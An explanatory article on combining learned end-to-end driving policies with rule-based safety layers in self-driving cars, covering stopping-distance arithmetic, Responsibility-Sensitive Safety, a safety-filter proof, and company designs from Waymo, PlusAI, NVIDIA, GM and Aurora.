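# Joining a learned driving policy with a reflexive safety layer

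## What a learned driving policy and a reflexive safety layer do

Many self-driving cars run two kinds of driving software together. A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path or a control command. Engineers train it on recordings of driving, in simulation, or both. A reflexive safety layer is a fast component, made mostly of explicit rules, that checks the policy's proposed actions and can block, replace or correct any that look dangerous. Its simplest response is to brake. The policy does nearly all of the driving. Developers disagree over whether to build the two separately or join them, and their arguments depend on details of what each one computes.

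### The learned policy

Older self-driving systems used a chain of modules. Perception software located objects, prediction software forecast their movements, a planner generated a path, and a controller converted the path into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the industry's move from that chain to end-to-end models, in which a single network is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving output. The inputs are typically camera images, the car's own motion, a map and the intended route. Some designs add radar, laser scans or sound.

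A learned driving policy outputs either a trajectory or a command. A trajectory is a planned path with a speed or time at each point over the next few seconds, which a conventional controller then follows. A command is a steering angle and an acceleration for the current instant. Software that checks the policy can compare a trajectory's several seconds of motion with the positions of other road users, but a command covers only the next moment, so the software has to work out where the car would end up.

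A driving system repeats its sense-compute-act cycle many times a second. Engineers call the number of complete cycles per second the control rate, and it varies between systems and between the parts of one system. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the usual pattern for an autonomous vehicle, in which the parts that plan the mission update less often than the parts that navigate. If a policy replans ten times a second, a car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 1.5 m between plans.

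According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training commonly runs in two phases. In the first, the network learns to predict what human drivers did, which yields smooth, natural driving in common situations. The network remains weak in rare situations, because the data contains few examples of them and human drivers respond to them inconsistently. The second phase uses reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous scenes, collected from the fleet or generated in simulation, to shift the network's parameters toward behaviour that earns a higher score.

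No amount of training covers every scene, and a driving network's output gives no warning when a scene is unfamiliar. The network produces a steering angle in the same format and at the same rate either way. Its performance, however, can drop sharply. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) trained a racing policy in simulation on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then ran it on three tracks with sharper corners and right turns. It crashed in 45 of 60 laps. When they also lowered the grip of the tyres, it crashed in all 60. A small racing network is a poor guide to how often a large driving model fails, and Nebot and Berrio Perez report that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond sensibly to construction zones and odd pedestrian behaviour that nobody programmed. The lack of warning is harder to fix with training,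 because a steering angle doesn't show how well the training data supported it.

### The three parts of a safety layer

Robotics researchers usually call the safety layer a safety filter. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the scattered literature on these filters and finds the same three parts under different names.

- The fallback is the action or planner that takes over when the system rejects the policy's proposal. In a car it can be as plain as braking to a stop. In the aircraft system Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).
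- The monitor judges whether a proposed action is safe.
- The intervention rule determines what the car does with that judgement: let the action through, alter it, or substitute the fallback.

The parts depend on one another. A good monitor checks whether the fallback could still save the car *after* the proposed action, as well as whether the car is about to hit something. A car closing on a wall too fast to stop is already in an unsafe state, even though it has touched nothing, and a monitor that checked only for contact would classify it as safe.

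Hsu and colleagues describe a simple case in which a robot enters a building it has no map of, and its sensors gradually identify free space. The fallback is full braking. At every cycle, the monitor computes whether the robot could still brake to a halt inside the known free space after taking the proposed action. If it could, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the robot brakes. Because the robot starts at rest in free space and every permitted action leaves it able to stop there, it can always stop within that space, though it may never use the fallback.

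Monitors check safety in two main ways. Some evaluate a function, often worked out in advance, that scores how safe a state is; others simulate the next few seconds as the car drives. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, contrast two kinds of intervention rule, switching and correcting. A switching rule leaves the policy in control until the car reaches the edge of the safe region, then hands control to the fallback. In principle this interferes least, but if the policy keeps driving the car toward the edge, control can alternate rapidly between the two, which passengers would feel as jerking. A correcting rule solves a small optimisation problem at each cycle to find the command closest to the policy's that still meets the safety condition, which gives smoother motion.

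A properly built layer protects the car whatever the policy proposes, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions its designers assumed, such as a minimum level of grip, a certain sensor range, and a limit on how hard other drivers brake. Caution also makes the car less useful, and in the extreme case the car stays safe by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype vehicles that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic.

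The safety layer needs to be fast because even a correct decision is useless if it comes too late to brake. It also needs to be simple because its job is to catch errors in the learned policy, which nobody can fully check. If the layer were about as complex as the policy, engineers could not fully check it either.

### Automatic emergency braking

The most familiar safety layer is automatic emergency braking, which backs up a human driver. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes to avoid or soften it. The standard sets US requirements for vehicles built from September 2029.

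Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* describes the steps. A camera identifies what is ahead, and radar measures how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing. Many cars combine the two readings so that each supports the other. The software then estimates the time to collision, in its simplest form by dividing the gap by the closing speed. A stationary car 30 m ahead of one travelling at 15 m/s is two seconds away. Production systems also allow for changing paths, sensor error and the chance that the driver will brake or swerve.

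Most systems respond in stages. They first warn the driver with a light or a sound, and may briefly prime the brakes. If the driver does nothing and the risk becomes critical, they brake automatically. The system keeps updating its risk estimate while the car slows, and may release the brakes if the vehicle ahead pulls away or leaves the lane. Calibration is a compromise because late braking may not prevent the crash, while needless braking can startle the driver and create a new hazard behind the car.

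The collision estimate is the monitor, hard braking is the fallback, and the staged response is the intervention rule. Many systems let the driver cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator. When a learned policy replaces the driver, designers have to decide whether to let the policy do the same.

### How much room a car needs

The arithmetic behind a braking monitor is short. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with constant deceleration *a*, after a delay *t* between the appearance of the hazard and the start of braking, needs a distance of

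$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t$$

A car travelling at 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s before it brakes at 6 m/s², stops in 23.25 m. It covers 4.5 m at full speed during the delay. Braking then takes 2.5 s at an average speed of 7.5 m/s, which adds 18.75 m.

The stopping distance is sensitive to the inputs. Another 0.2 s of delay adds 3 m, which is one reason to keep the layer fast. If a slippery road halves the available braking to 3 m/s², the distance rises to 42 m, and a monitor still set for dry asphalt will approve actions that end in a crash. With the original braking, doubling the speed to 30 m/s raises the distance to 84 m, because the braking term grows with the square of speed. A fixed time to collision is therefore a poor trigger. To avoid hitting a stationary object, the layer must start responding at least 1.55 s before impact at 15 m/s and 2.8 s before impact at 30 m/s.

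Most of the time the thing ahead is another moving car, which needs room to stop as well. The best-known rule for this case comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, published at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They start from the legal idea that drivers owe one another reasonable care, and try to turn it into mathematics. The aim is narrower than a car that never crashes. A car hemmed in by traffic on a highway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it, so the rules aim instead at a car that never *causes* a crash. For one car following another in a single lane, the smallest safe gap is

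$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \,\right]_+$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, the delay *t* of the simpler formula.
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that response time.
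- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking the rear car promises to apply afterwards.
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.
- $[\;]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, assuming it accelerates during its response time. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula gives a safe gap of 23.25 m for the numbers above. If both cars travel at 15 m/s and the front car might brake at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 9.2 m. If the rear car might also accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response time, the gap grows to about 10.8 m.

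When the gap falls below this minimum, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous and prescribe a "proper response". Within the response time, the rear car must start braking at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. They prove that a car that always follows this rule will never hit the one in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. The gap formula can thus serve as a monitor, with the proper response as its fallback. The check takes little computation because software can treat each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest resulting limit.

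The guarantee depends heavily on the proviso about the front car's braking. If $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is set very high, the guarantee covers nearly everything, but the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would keep traffic from flowing. A low value allows natural-looking gaps but gives less protection against a hard stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to fix these values, since they amount to what one road user may assume about another. The rules also cover two cars heading toward each other in one lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that both cars share the duty to avoid a collision, and that the safe distance has to account for both cars' response times and braking.

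### Where the idea came from

Pairing clever control with simple control is older than learned driving. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, built a robot's control system in layers, starting with one that only avoided contact with objects. He debugged that layer thoroughly, never altered it, and added layers for wandering and exploring on top. The bottom layer kept running if the upper ones failed to produce a result in time. But the higher layers could override the lower ones, which is the reverse of a safety layer that can override the driving policy.

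That last word comes from the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented as a way to replace software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple, trusted one when the complex one risks taking the system out of safe bounds. They demonstrated this with a computer balancing an upside-down pendulum and invited audience members to insert bugs into its control software. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and pointed to the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller is backed up by one based on control laws from the older 747. *An Empirical Analysis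 of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. Engineers now use neural networks as the complex controller, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) does. The decision module can also return control to the complex controller once the danger has passed, a step that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explicitly includes.

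### A scale of coupling

Current designs differ in how much information passes between the policy and the layer. With a separate layer, only the policy's output passes between them. Hsu and colleagues explain that this allows one team to design the policy without building safety into it and another to design the layer without knowing the task.

In a design with shared information, the policy and the safety layer remain separate but exchange more data while the car drives. They may share what the sensors have found, alternative plans, or a measure of confidence. Borquez and Fisac, for instance, score how familiar the current sensor readings are to the policy and make the layer more cautious when the score is low. Information can also flow from the layer to the policy, which then plans around the layer's likely interventions.

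Shared training makes the safety mechanism part of the learning process. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy learns little from an abrupt switch to a fallback, because the executed action no longer depends on what the policy proposed. Their system instead executes $(1-\lambda)$ times the policy's action plus $\lambda$ times a safe controller's action, where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows, and training adjusts the policy through this blend. They tested it on simulated control tasks and a physical cart balancing a pole, not on cars. Sha, who worked on Simplex, is a co-author.

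The learned policy alone is at the far end of the scale, with no separate component checking its output. Safety then has to come from the training data and from rewards for avoiding collisions and keeping wider margins. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as a single network that takes in camera images and controls the vehicle, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. In the supervised product, a human driver still watches the road and can take over. A car can also combine positions on the scale. For example, a manufacturer could train a policy with the safety rules built in and still fit an emergency brake that shares nothing with the policy.

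## The case for keeping the safety layer separate

Engineers who keep the safety layer separate from the policy argue that they can verify a small rule-based checker, but nobody can verify a large driving network. If the checker makes the final decision on every action, they reason, the car is as safe as the checker, however badly the network drives. Developers can then retrain the network as often as they like without revisiting the safety argument. There is a mathematical proof that such a car is as safe as its checker, but the claims about verification and retraining are harder to establish for a real car.

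### Why verify the checker and not the network

The case against verifying the network comes partly from companies that build such networks. In *Inside PlusAI's AV2.0 Approach*, Daly (2025), chief architect at the self-driving truck software company PlusAI, concedes that because the company's driving model learns entirely from data, nobody can prove mathematically that it will always decide correctly. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

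Testing, the obvious substitute for proof, works poorly for rare events. Hsu and colleagues point out that a system can fail every time in some unusual condition and still pass as statistically safe, because the condition hardly ever appears in the sample.

A checker is easier to verify because it has a narrower job. Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with a gap *g*, a speed *v* and a braking deceleration *a*. Its spare stopping room, ignoring any delay, is

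$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The car can still stop as long as *h* is zero or more. Wang and colleagues explain that, by Nagumo's theorem, an engineer can prove the car can stay in that region forever by showing that at every point on the region's edge, at least one available command keeps *h* from falling. The engineer doesn't have to examine every possible future drive. Braking at *a* keeps *h* constant, because the gap and the distance needed to stop both shrink at a rate of *v*. This completes the proof, and no comparable argument exists for a network with millions of parameters.

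Engineers can also apply such a proof to the software that runs in the vehicle. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes a process that converts proven monitor conditions into plain arithmetic, using a further proof, and then into machine code. The paper extends the method to systems with noisy sensors and imprecise actuators.

The claim that a safety checker can be verified is strongest when it checks a narrow property, such as not hitting an object ahead. Wang and colleagues warn that a function that certifies safety is not necessarily easy to verify. Numerical methods can find close to the largest possible safe region for a system with few variables, such as their example of a small car on a track, described by its position, heading, speed and turn rate. For systems with many more variables, they recommend learning the function with a neural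 network, which brings back some of the difficulty that the checker was meant to avoid.

### The all-time safety theorem

Hsu and colleagues prove the central claim for safety layers in general, and Borquez and Fisac restate it in a shorter form. The proof needs four pieces of notation:

- $\eta$ is what the car knows at a given cycle, from its starting information and everything it has sensed since.
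- $\pi_{\text{fb}}(\eta)$ is the action the fallback would take.
- $\Delta(\eta, u)$ is the monitor's score for an action $u$. The action passes if the score is zero or more.
- $\phi(\eta, u)$ is the action the car actually carries out when the policy proposes $u$.

A state is *certified* if the fallback's own action passes the monitor there, that is, if $\Delta(\eta, \pi_{\text{fb}}(\eta)) \ge 0$. The theorem then requires three things of the layer:

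- The monitor is valid. An action passes only if the car is not already in a failure state and the fallback could keep it out of one forever afterwards, under every disturbance the designers allowed for.
- In a certified state, the intervention rule always produces an action that passes, whatever the policy proposed.
- An action that passes always leads to another certified state.

If all three hold and the car starts in a certified state, it never enters a failure state, for any policy whatsoever. The proof is an induction over control cycles:

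1. At cycle 0, the car is in a certified state by assumption.
2. Suppose it is in a certified state at cycle *k*. The intervention rule then produces an action that passes.
3. Because the monitor is valid, the car is not in a failure state at cycle *k*.
4. Because passing actions lead to certified states, the car is in a certified state at cycle *k* + 1, and the argument repeats from step 2.

The policy only supplies the proposal $u$, and the argument holds for every $u$. The guarantee is therefore the same whether $u$ comes from a well-trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator.

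This example shows how one cycle's approval protects the next. A car is travelling at 15 m/s toward a wall, can brake at 6 m/s², and decides ten times a second. It needs 18.75 m to stop, again ignoring delay. At 21 m from the wall, the policy proposes to hold its speed. That would use 1.5 m and leave 19.5 m, which is enough to stop, so the monitor approves the action. At 19.5 m, the policy proposes the same action, but it would leave only 18 m, so the monitor rejects it and the car brakes, stopping 0.75 m short of the wall. The braking was certain to work because the monitor had checked one cycle earlier that the car would still have room to stop.

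Borquez and Fisac state explicitly that passing actions must lead to certified states, a requirement that Hsu and colleagues leave implicit. Without it, a valid but overly cautious monitor could approve an action that leads to a safe state and then, in that state, reject every action, including the fallback. A layer that switches to the fallback would still be safe, because the earlier approval established that the fallback works from there. A layer that searches for the nearest passing action would find none, and its behaviour would be undefined.

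The theorem covers both kinds of layer, and Hsu and colleagues use it to rederive the guarantees of several older methods. One of these methods simulates every outcome the allowed disturbances could produce over a fixed number of steps, and accepts an action only if every outcome avoids failure and ends in a region already known to be safe. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the theorem to requirements about the order and timing of events as well as about which states to avoid.

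For a road car, the conditions amount to a list of assumptions about the world:

- The car is inside the layer's operational design domain, so the layer's model of the car is right and disturbances stay within the assumed bounds.
- What the car knows is consistent with what is really there. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the proof applies to a road without the pedestrian.
- The system starts in a certified state, so a human driver can't hand over control a metre from a wall.
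- The car carries out the chosen action on time, which takes working brakes, power and computers.
- Nothing fails between one decision and the next. The proof covers only the instants at which the car decides, and Hsu and colleagues caution that designers must deal with the intervals separately.
- The designers' definition of failure includes everything that matters. A layer that guards against collisions gives no assurance about red lights.

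Borquez and Fisac's racing policy shows how much the theorem helps when its assumptions hold. The policy crashed in most of its laps when it drove alone and finished all 60 with a safety filter, whether they set the filter to be cautious or permissive. But they had built the filter from the simulator's own equations of motion, so its model was exact, which no model of a real car is. When they lowered the grip without updating the filter's model, the permissive version crashed in 10 of 60 laps.

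*Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that any fallback will do if the monitor accurately predicts whether it will succeed, so the proof does not require the fallback to be good, or even rule-based. A weak fallback restricts the learned policy more but does not make the car less safe, because the layer steps in often to keep the car within the small set of situations that the fallback can handle. Hsu and colleagues therefore see promise in fallbacks trained by reinforcement learning, with the monitor testing each one by simulation as the car drives. Even a network that nobody can verify may be acceptable as a fallback if a verifiable monitor checks it every cycle.

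### What free retraining requires

Because the theorem holds for every policy, a new version of the network needs no new proof, a major practical advantage for companies that update their networks constantly. Hsu and colleagues also show that a policy designed without regard for safety can score as well on its task as the best policy designed to be safe, provided it runs with the least restrictive filter possible. This filter blocks only those actions that would take the car out of the largest region where safety can be maintained.

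The result assumes that the safety layer uses the largest safe region. Designers rarely know that region, so real layers use a smaller one and block some good driving too. The equality also applies only to the best policy with the filter running. If a team trains a network without the filter and adds the filter afterwards, the safety guarantee still holds, but the car may no longer drive well.

### How three companies build it

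NVIDIA's Safety Force Field is the published industrial design closest to the theorem. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the single principle that everyone in traffic should carry out a safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before it is too late. For a car, the procedure is to brake firmly to a stop while holding the lane or steadying the steering.

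The software calculates which stretch of road each vehicle could occupy, and when, if it carried out its safety procedure. The calculation covers braking from the gentlest the procedure permits to the hardest physically possible. Nistér and colleagues call the result the vehicle's claimed set. If two claimed sets are about to overlap, the software tests combinations of steering and acceleration and accepts any that would reduce the overlap at least as much as the safety procedure would. For instance, a car closing on the one ahead must brake, but the car in front may carry on, since its braking would make the overlap worse. The driving software can then choose any of the accepted combinations, and Nistér and colleagues say the calculation can be layered on top of any driving software. Ng and Fenton (2019) presented it as an independent supervisor of the main planner in a conference talk,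 *Planning Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

The Safety Force Field's proof works by contradiction. A claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure, so if everyone starts the procedure before any sets overlap, none will overlap later and there can be no collision. This guarantee depends on everyone following the procedure. A single equipped car among ordinary drivers gets only a guarantee that it never adds to the danger, similar to the blame-based guarantee of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye complained that NVIDIA had withdrawn from talks on a safety partnership and then announced a near copy of RSS. Nistér and colleagues stress that their method considers forward and sideways room together, which lets a car edge diagonally into a congested lane. Rules that require enough room in one direction or the other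 would forbid that.

Nistér and colleagues also argue for separation for a reason unrelated to network size. Their Safety Force Field ignores right of way, so the car must brake even for a cyclist who should have yielded. A layer that took priority into account would depend on reading traffic lights, signs and maps correctly, and an error in any of them could switch off collision protection, so Nistér and colleagues would rather put traffic rules in another layer and validate collision avoidance by itself.

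PlusAI puts more into its checker, which it calls Guardrails. Confusingly, Reflex is the name of its learned driving policy, not its safety layer. Ganguli and Saggu write in *No Handoffs, No Fumbles* that Reflex learns from more than six million miles of driving by professional truckers and produces several possible trajectories. Guardrails, which they describe as independent, then removes the unsafe ones. Daly lists some of its rules: avoid collisions, keep a safe distance, don't approach blind corners at speed, and obey traffic laws and local restrictions. If no trajectory passes, the truck makes a controlled stop.

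The truck also has a backup for broken hardware. Daly describes a second computer, with its own sensors and power supply, that monitors the main system for faults and can steer the truck to a safe stop, preferably off the highway. Guardrails checks for a different problem, bad decisions from a working system. A network that runs normally but fails to detect a stalled car might show no fault for the backup to find.

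Waymo has by far the most driverless experience of the three, and its layer differs most from the small rule-based checker in the original argument. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Thirumalai calls an independent onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding a service with no human driver. The layer checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. But he describes the layer itself as AI-based, drawing on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI.

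Learned components may well improve Waymo's layer, because a learned checker could recognise dangers that nobody thought to write a rule for. But the argument for separation was that engineers can verify the checker, and a checker with large learned components needs the same kind of statistical evidence as the policy. In an older description, PlusAI also said its "safety envelope" combined rules with neural networks, whereas Daly presents Guardrails as rule-based. Keeping a layer separate from the policy therefore doesn't determine whether the layer is rule-based or learned.

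### What the companies do not disclose

In these accounts, none of the three companies gives a proof for the checker it uses today or says how often the checker steps in. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. That is good evidence for the whole system, but it can't show how much of the safety comes from the validation layer. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios noted that stricter standards would also favour Waymo because of its long head start over rivals such as Tesla and Wayve. PlusAI has less of a track record. Its trucks carry paid freight in Texas with a safety driver aboard, according to PlusAI's *Our Software Architecture*, and the public part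 of its safety case lists claims without the test results behind them.

In University of Colorado Boulder's *Toward safer self-driving cars*, computer scientist Majid Zamani says that existing autonomy software is not formally proven to work all the time. He then discusses Waymo's taxis, and evidently does not think that having a validation layer provides that proof.

The companies are vaguest about the checker's inputs. Waymo describes one large model that fuses the sensor data, identifies objects, generates trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The validation layer therefore probably gets at least some of its information from the model whose trajectories it checks. Waymo does not say whether the layer has any perception of its own.

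The evidence on PlusAI supports the same conclusion. The company's published safety case includes a rule-based check on combinations of "World State" and motion forecast, and World State is the output of its perception model. If that check is Guardrails, then Guardrails depends on Reflex for its information about the road. The backup system is not fully separate either, since PlusAI's diagram of the truck's sensors shows the main system using the backup's radar.

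In 2019, Nistér and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed running the Safety Force Field calculation on three redundant perception systems and permitting only the actions that a majority of them allowed. NVIDIA now gives less detail. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but it does not mention Safety Force Field. NVIDIA's description of the Alpamayo software does not explain where those checks get their perception data.

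The theorem lets developers change the policy freely because nothing in the safety layer depends on it. If the checker reads the policy's perception, both may miss the same object, and retraining the policy also changes the checker's inputs, so a previously valid checker may no longer be valid. The company then has to re-examine its safety layer with every update or freeze the shared perception.

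## The case for joining the two

Developers who join the policy and the safety layer give up some of the independence that the all-time safety theorem relies on. In return, they hope to fix five faults of a separate layer: it brakes for harmless things, brakes late, has no better plan than the one it rejects, leaves the policy as opaque as before, and costs too much. Some of these complaints apply more to crude layers than to separation itself.

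### GM's Compound AI

General Motors has published the fullest argument for joining a learned driving policy with a reflexive safety layer. Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at the company, sets out a four-part design in *Compound AI*.

- Shared encoders are neural networks that fuse the raw sensor readings into embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising the scene.
- Perception decoders translate the embeddings into outputs an engineer can read, such as the tracks of other road users and a map of the road.
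- The trajectory generator takes in both the embeddings and the decoded tracks and map.
- Guardrails check the resulting trajectories against physics, drivable space and safety margins, and can use the decoded tracks and map to do so.

The trajectory generator also receives the embeddings because decoders discard information. Ganguli and Saggu at PlusAI say that if perception doesn't label something, the planner may never take it into account.

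Training also links the parts. It uses errors in the trajectory to adjust the shared encoders, and it uses the perception outputs to calculate rewards that favour progress and penalise collisions and crossed boundaries. The policy should therefore learn to stay within many of the limits that the guardrails enforce on the road.

Agarwal distinguishes this from "end-to-end with safety guardrails", in which developers put constraints around a finished end-to-end model. He says such a model is safer than an unguarded one but is still hard to interpret and validate, and still needs a lot of data. Both designs have guardrails, so the difference is the readable perception and its use in planning, checking and training.

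Actual systems don't follow that distinction strictly. PlusAI has an independent guardrail layer, but its driving model also reports lane markings, traffic lights and detected objects. Waymo trains its model end to end, extracts objects and road layout from it for validation and training rewards, and adds a separate validation layer. The name "compound AI" isn't a reliable guide to a system's design either. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a more modular system, in which engineers develop perception, planning and actuation independently, keep several independent sensing paths, and specify the RSS safety rules explicitly instead of having a network learn them.

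Agarwal claims that GM's Compound AI design needs less data to reach a given standard, speeds up development, generalises well and offers a path to stronger safety assurance. He gives reasons for these claims but no measurements. The article contains no crash rates, data volumes or comparison with a guarded end-to-end model. GM also says that eyes-off driving, the most demanding use, has not yet reached its retail customers, so there is no public record of its performance.

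### Mistakes and deliberate manoeuvres

Suppose a delivery van has stopped half in the lane and the policy plans a path around it. At 10 m/s, with the same delay and braking as in the earlier examples, the car needs 11.3 m to stop. Once the van is closer than that, a monitor that checks only the strip of road straight ahead will brake, even if the planned path clears the van by a metre.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault, in which a fixed box in front of the car triggers needless braking for vehicles parked at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on curves. The paper adds a rule-based guard to an already trained driving network. The guard treats an obstacle as a threat only if it lies within a corridor along the network's planned path. If the path bends steadily to one side to get around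 the obstacle, the corridor narrows and the guard allows the swerve.

Other useful information doesn't appear in the path. In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024), a co-founder of the self-driving truck company Aurora, gives the example of a tight lane change in which a driver in the next lane slows slightly, perhaps to make room. He uses it to argue that nobody can write good driving down as a list of rules. In the same situation, a rule-based checker without the policy's prediction of what the other driver will do has to judge the gap from distances and speeds, and may well reject a merge that an experienced driver would make.

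Defenders of separation can answer that a safety layer doesn't need access to the policy's internals to recognise a swerve, because the policy can output its planned path. Waymo and PlusAI already give their layers whole trajectories to check. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field also permits steering that reduces the danger at least as much as braking would.

Sharing the policy's predictions is riskier. If the policy wrongly predicts that the other driver will yield, a safety layer that relies on the prediction will approve the merge because of the error it was supposed to catch. A plan to swerve also doesn't show that the policy has assessed the scene correctly, since a network that estimates the van's width incorrectly will still produce a smooth path around it.

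### Late, hard braking

A safety layer that intervenes only at the edge of the safe region has to intervene hard. From 15 m/s, stopping at a gentle 3 m/s² takes 37.5 m, while stopping at 8 m/s² takes about 14 m. Waiting until the last moment leaves the policy in control for another 23 m, but passengers feel much harder braking.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several safety architectures in simulation, including one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The RSS architecture's interventions required braking at 8 m/s², and the car could not keep driving normally in any test where an object remained in front of it.

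Shared information can make the safety layer's response more gradual. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a guard that considers the network's confidence that a traffic light is red. If confidence is low, the guard partially restricts the car's speed instead of forcing an abrupt stop. Joint training might also reduce the need for intervention by teaching the policy to slow down before its safety margin runs out.

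But a separate layer can also act gradually, as it does in staged emergency braking and with correcting rules. In the Safety Shell tests, the design that rarely needed to brake at 8 m/s² had three parallel driving channels, so its advantage isn't evidence for tying the layer more closely to the policy.

The rest of the complaint concerns a tradeoff that automatic emergency braking also faces, between braking early but sometimes needlessly and braking late but hard. Knowing the policy's planned trajectory helps, because it shows whether the plan includes slowing down, but again the layer needs nothing else from the policy.

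### Blocking a plan without a better one

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their guard, which cannot supply a safe trajectory that the driving network never proposed. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, no permitted command would let the car continue, so the guard stopped it. The car avoided a collision but ran out of time on its route.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based planner with a learned one. It describes verification as a safety floor and trajectory selection as a performance ceiling. Rejecting bad plans limits how badly the car can drive, but to drive well, the car also needs a good alternative plan.

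Aurora therefore builds its limits into the choice of plan. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the company's software proposes a broad set of behaviours, ranks them, follows the best and repeats this many times a second. The software proposes only trajectories that a truck can physically drive, and it enforces more complex requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another, when ranking them. If the ranking rules out one option, others are already available.

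Aurora's engineers also write some rules as *invariants*, conditions that must hold throughout the drive. One is that the truck must stop at red lights. According to Bagnell, many of these rules cover rare events, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate, that expert drivers have experienced too rarely to provide good examples. The system learns most other driving behaviour from human demonstrations.

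Urmson contrasts this with "patching ad-hoc bits of code onto the output" of an end-to-end model. A policy that imitates people may learn to roll through stop signs, so its developers add code to force a stop, then more code for the next bad habit, until nobody can maintain the result. Bagnell adds that engineers can write a rule against leaving the roadway only if the system has a meaningful internal representation of "roadway". That is a good argument against patching an opaque model, but a separate safety layer with its own perception could represent the road itself.

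The safety layer could also have its own planner, which would let it do more than brake. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, pair a driving network with a conventional planner. Their software builds a risk map around the car, with higher values near other road users, on lines the car may not cross, and at intersections where it lacks right of way. Under the map's traffic rules, the car loses its right of way at an intersection if an emergency vehicle is within 20 m of the intersection or should reach it within 10 seconds. When the network's path looks too risky, the conventional planner takes over and searches for a safer one. This planner drives less like a human, which Janssen and colleagues accept because its job is to keep the car safe in unfamiliar situations.

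In simulated encounters with vehicles running red lights, the combined system had 89% fewer collisions than the network alone. However, it relied on the network's object detections and on perfect information from the simulator about speeds, lanes and which vehicles were emergency vehicles. The result supports giving the safety layer a proper planner, but doesn't show that a separate layer could perceive enough on real roads to use one.

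### A policy that remains opaque

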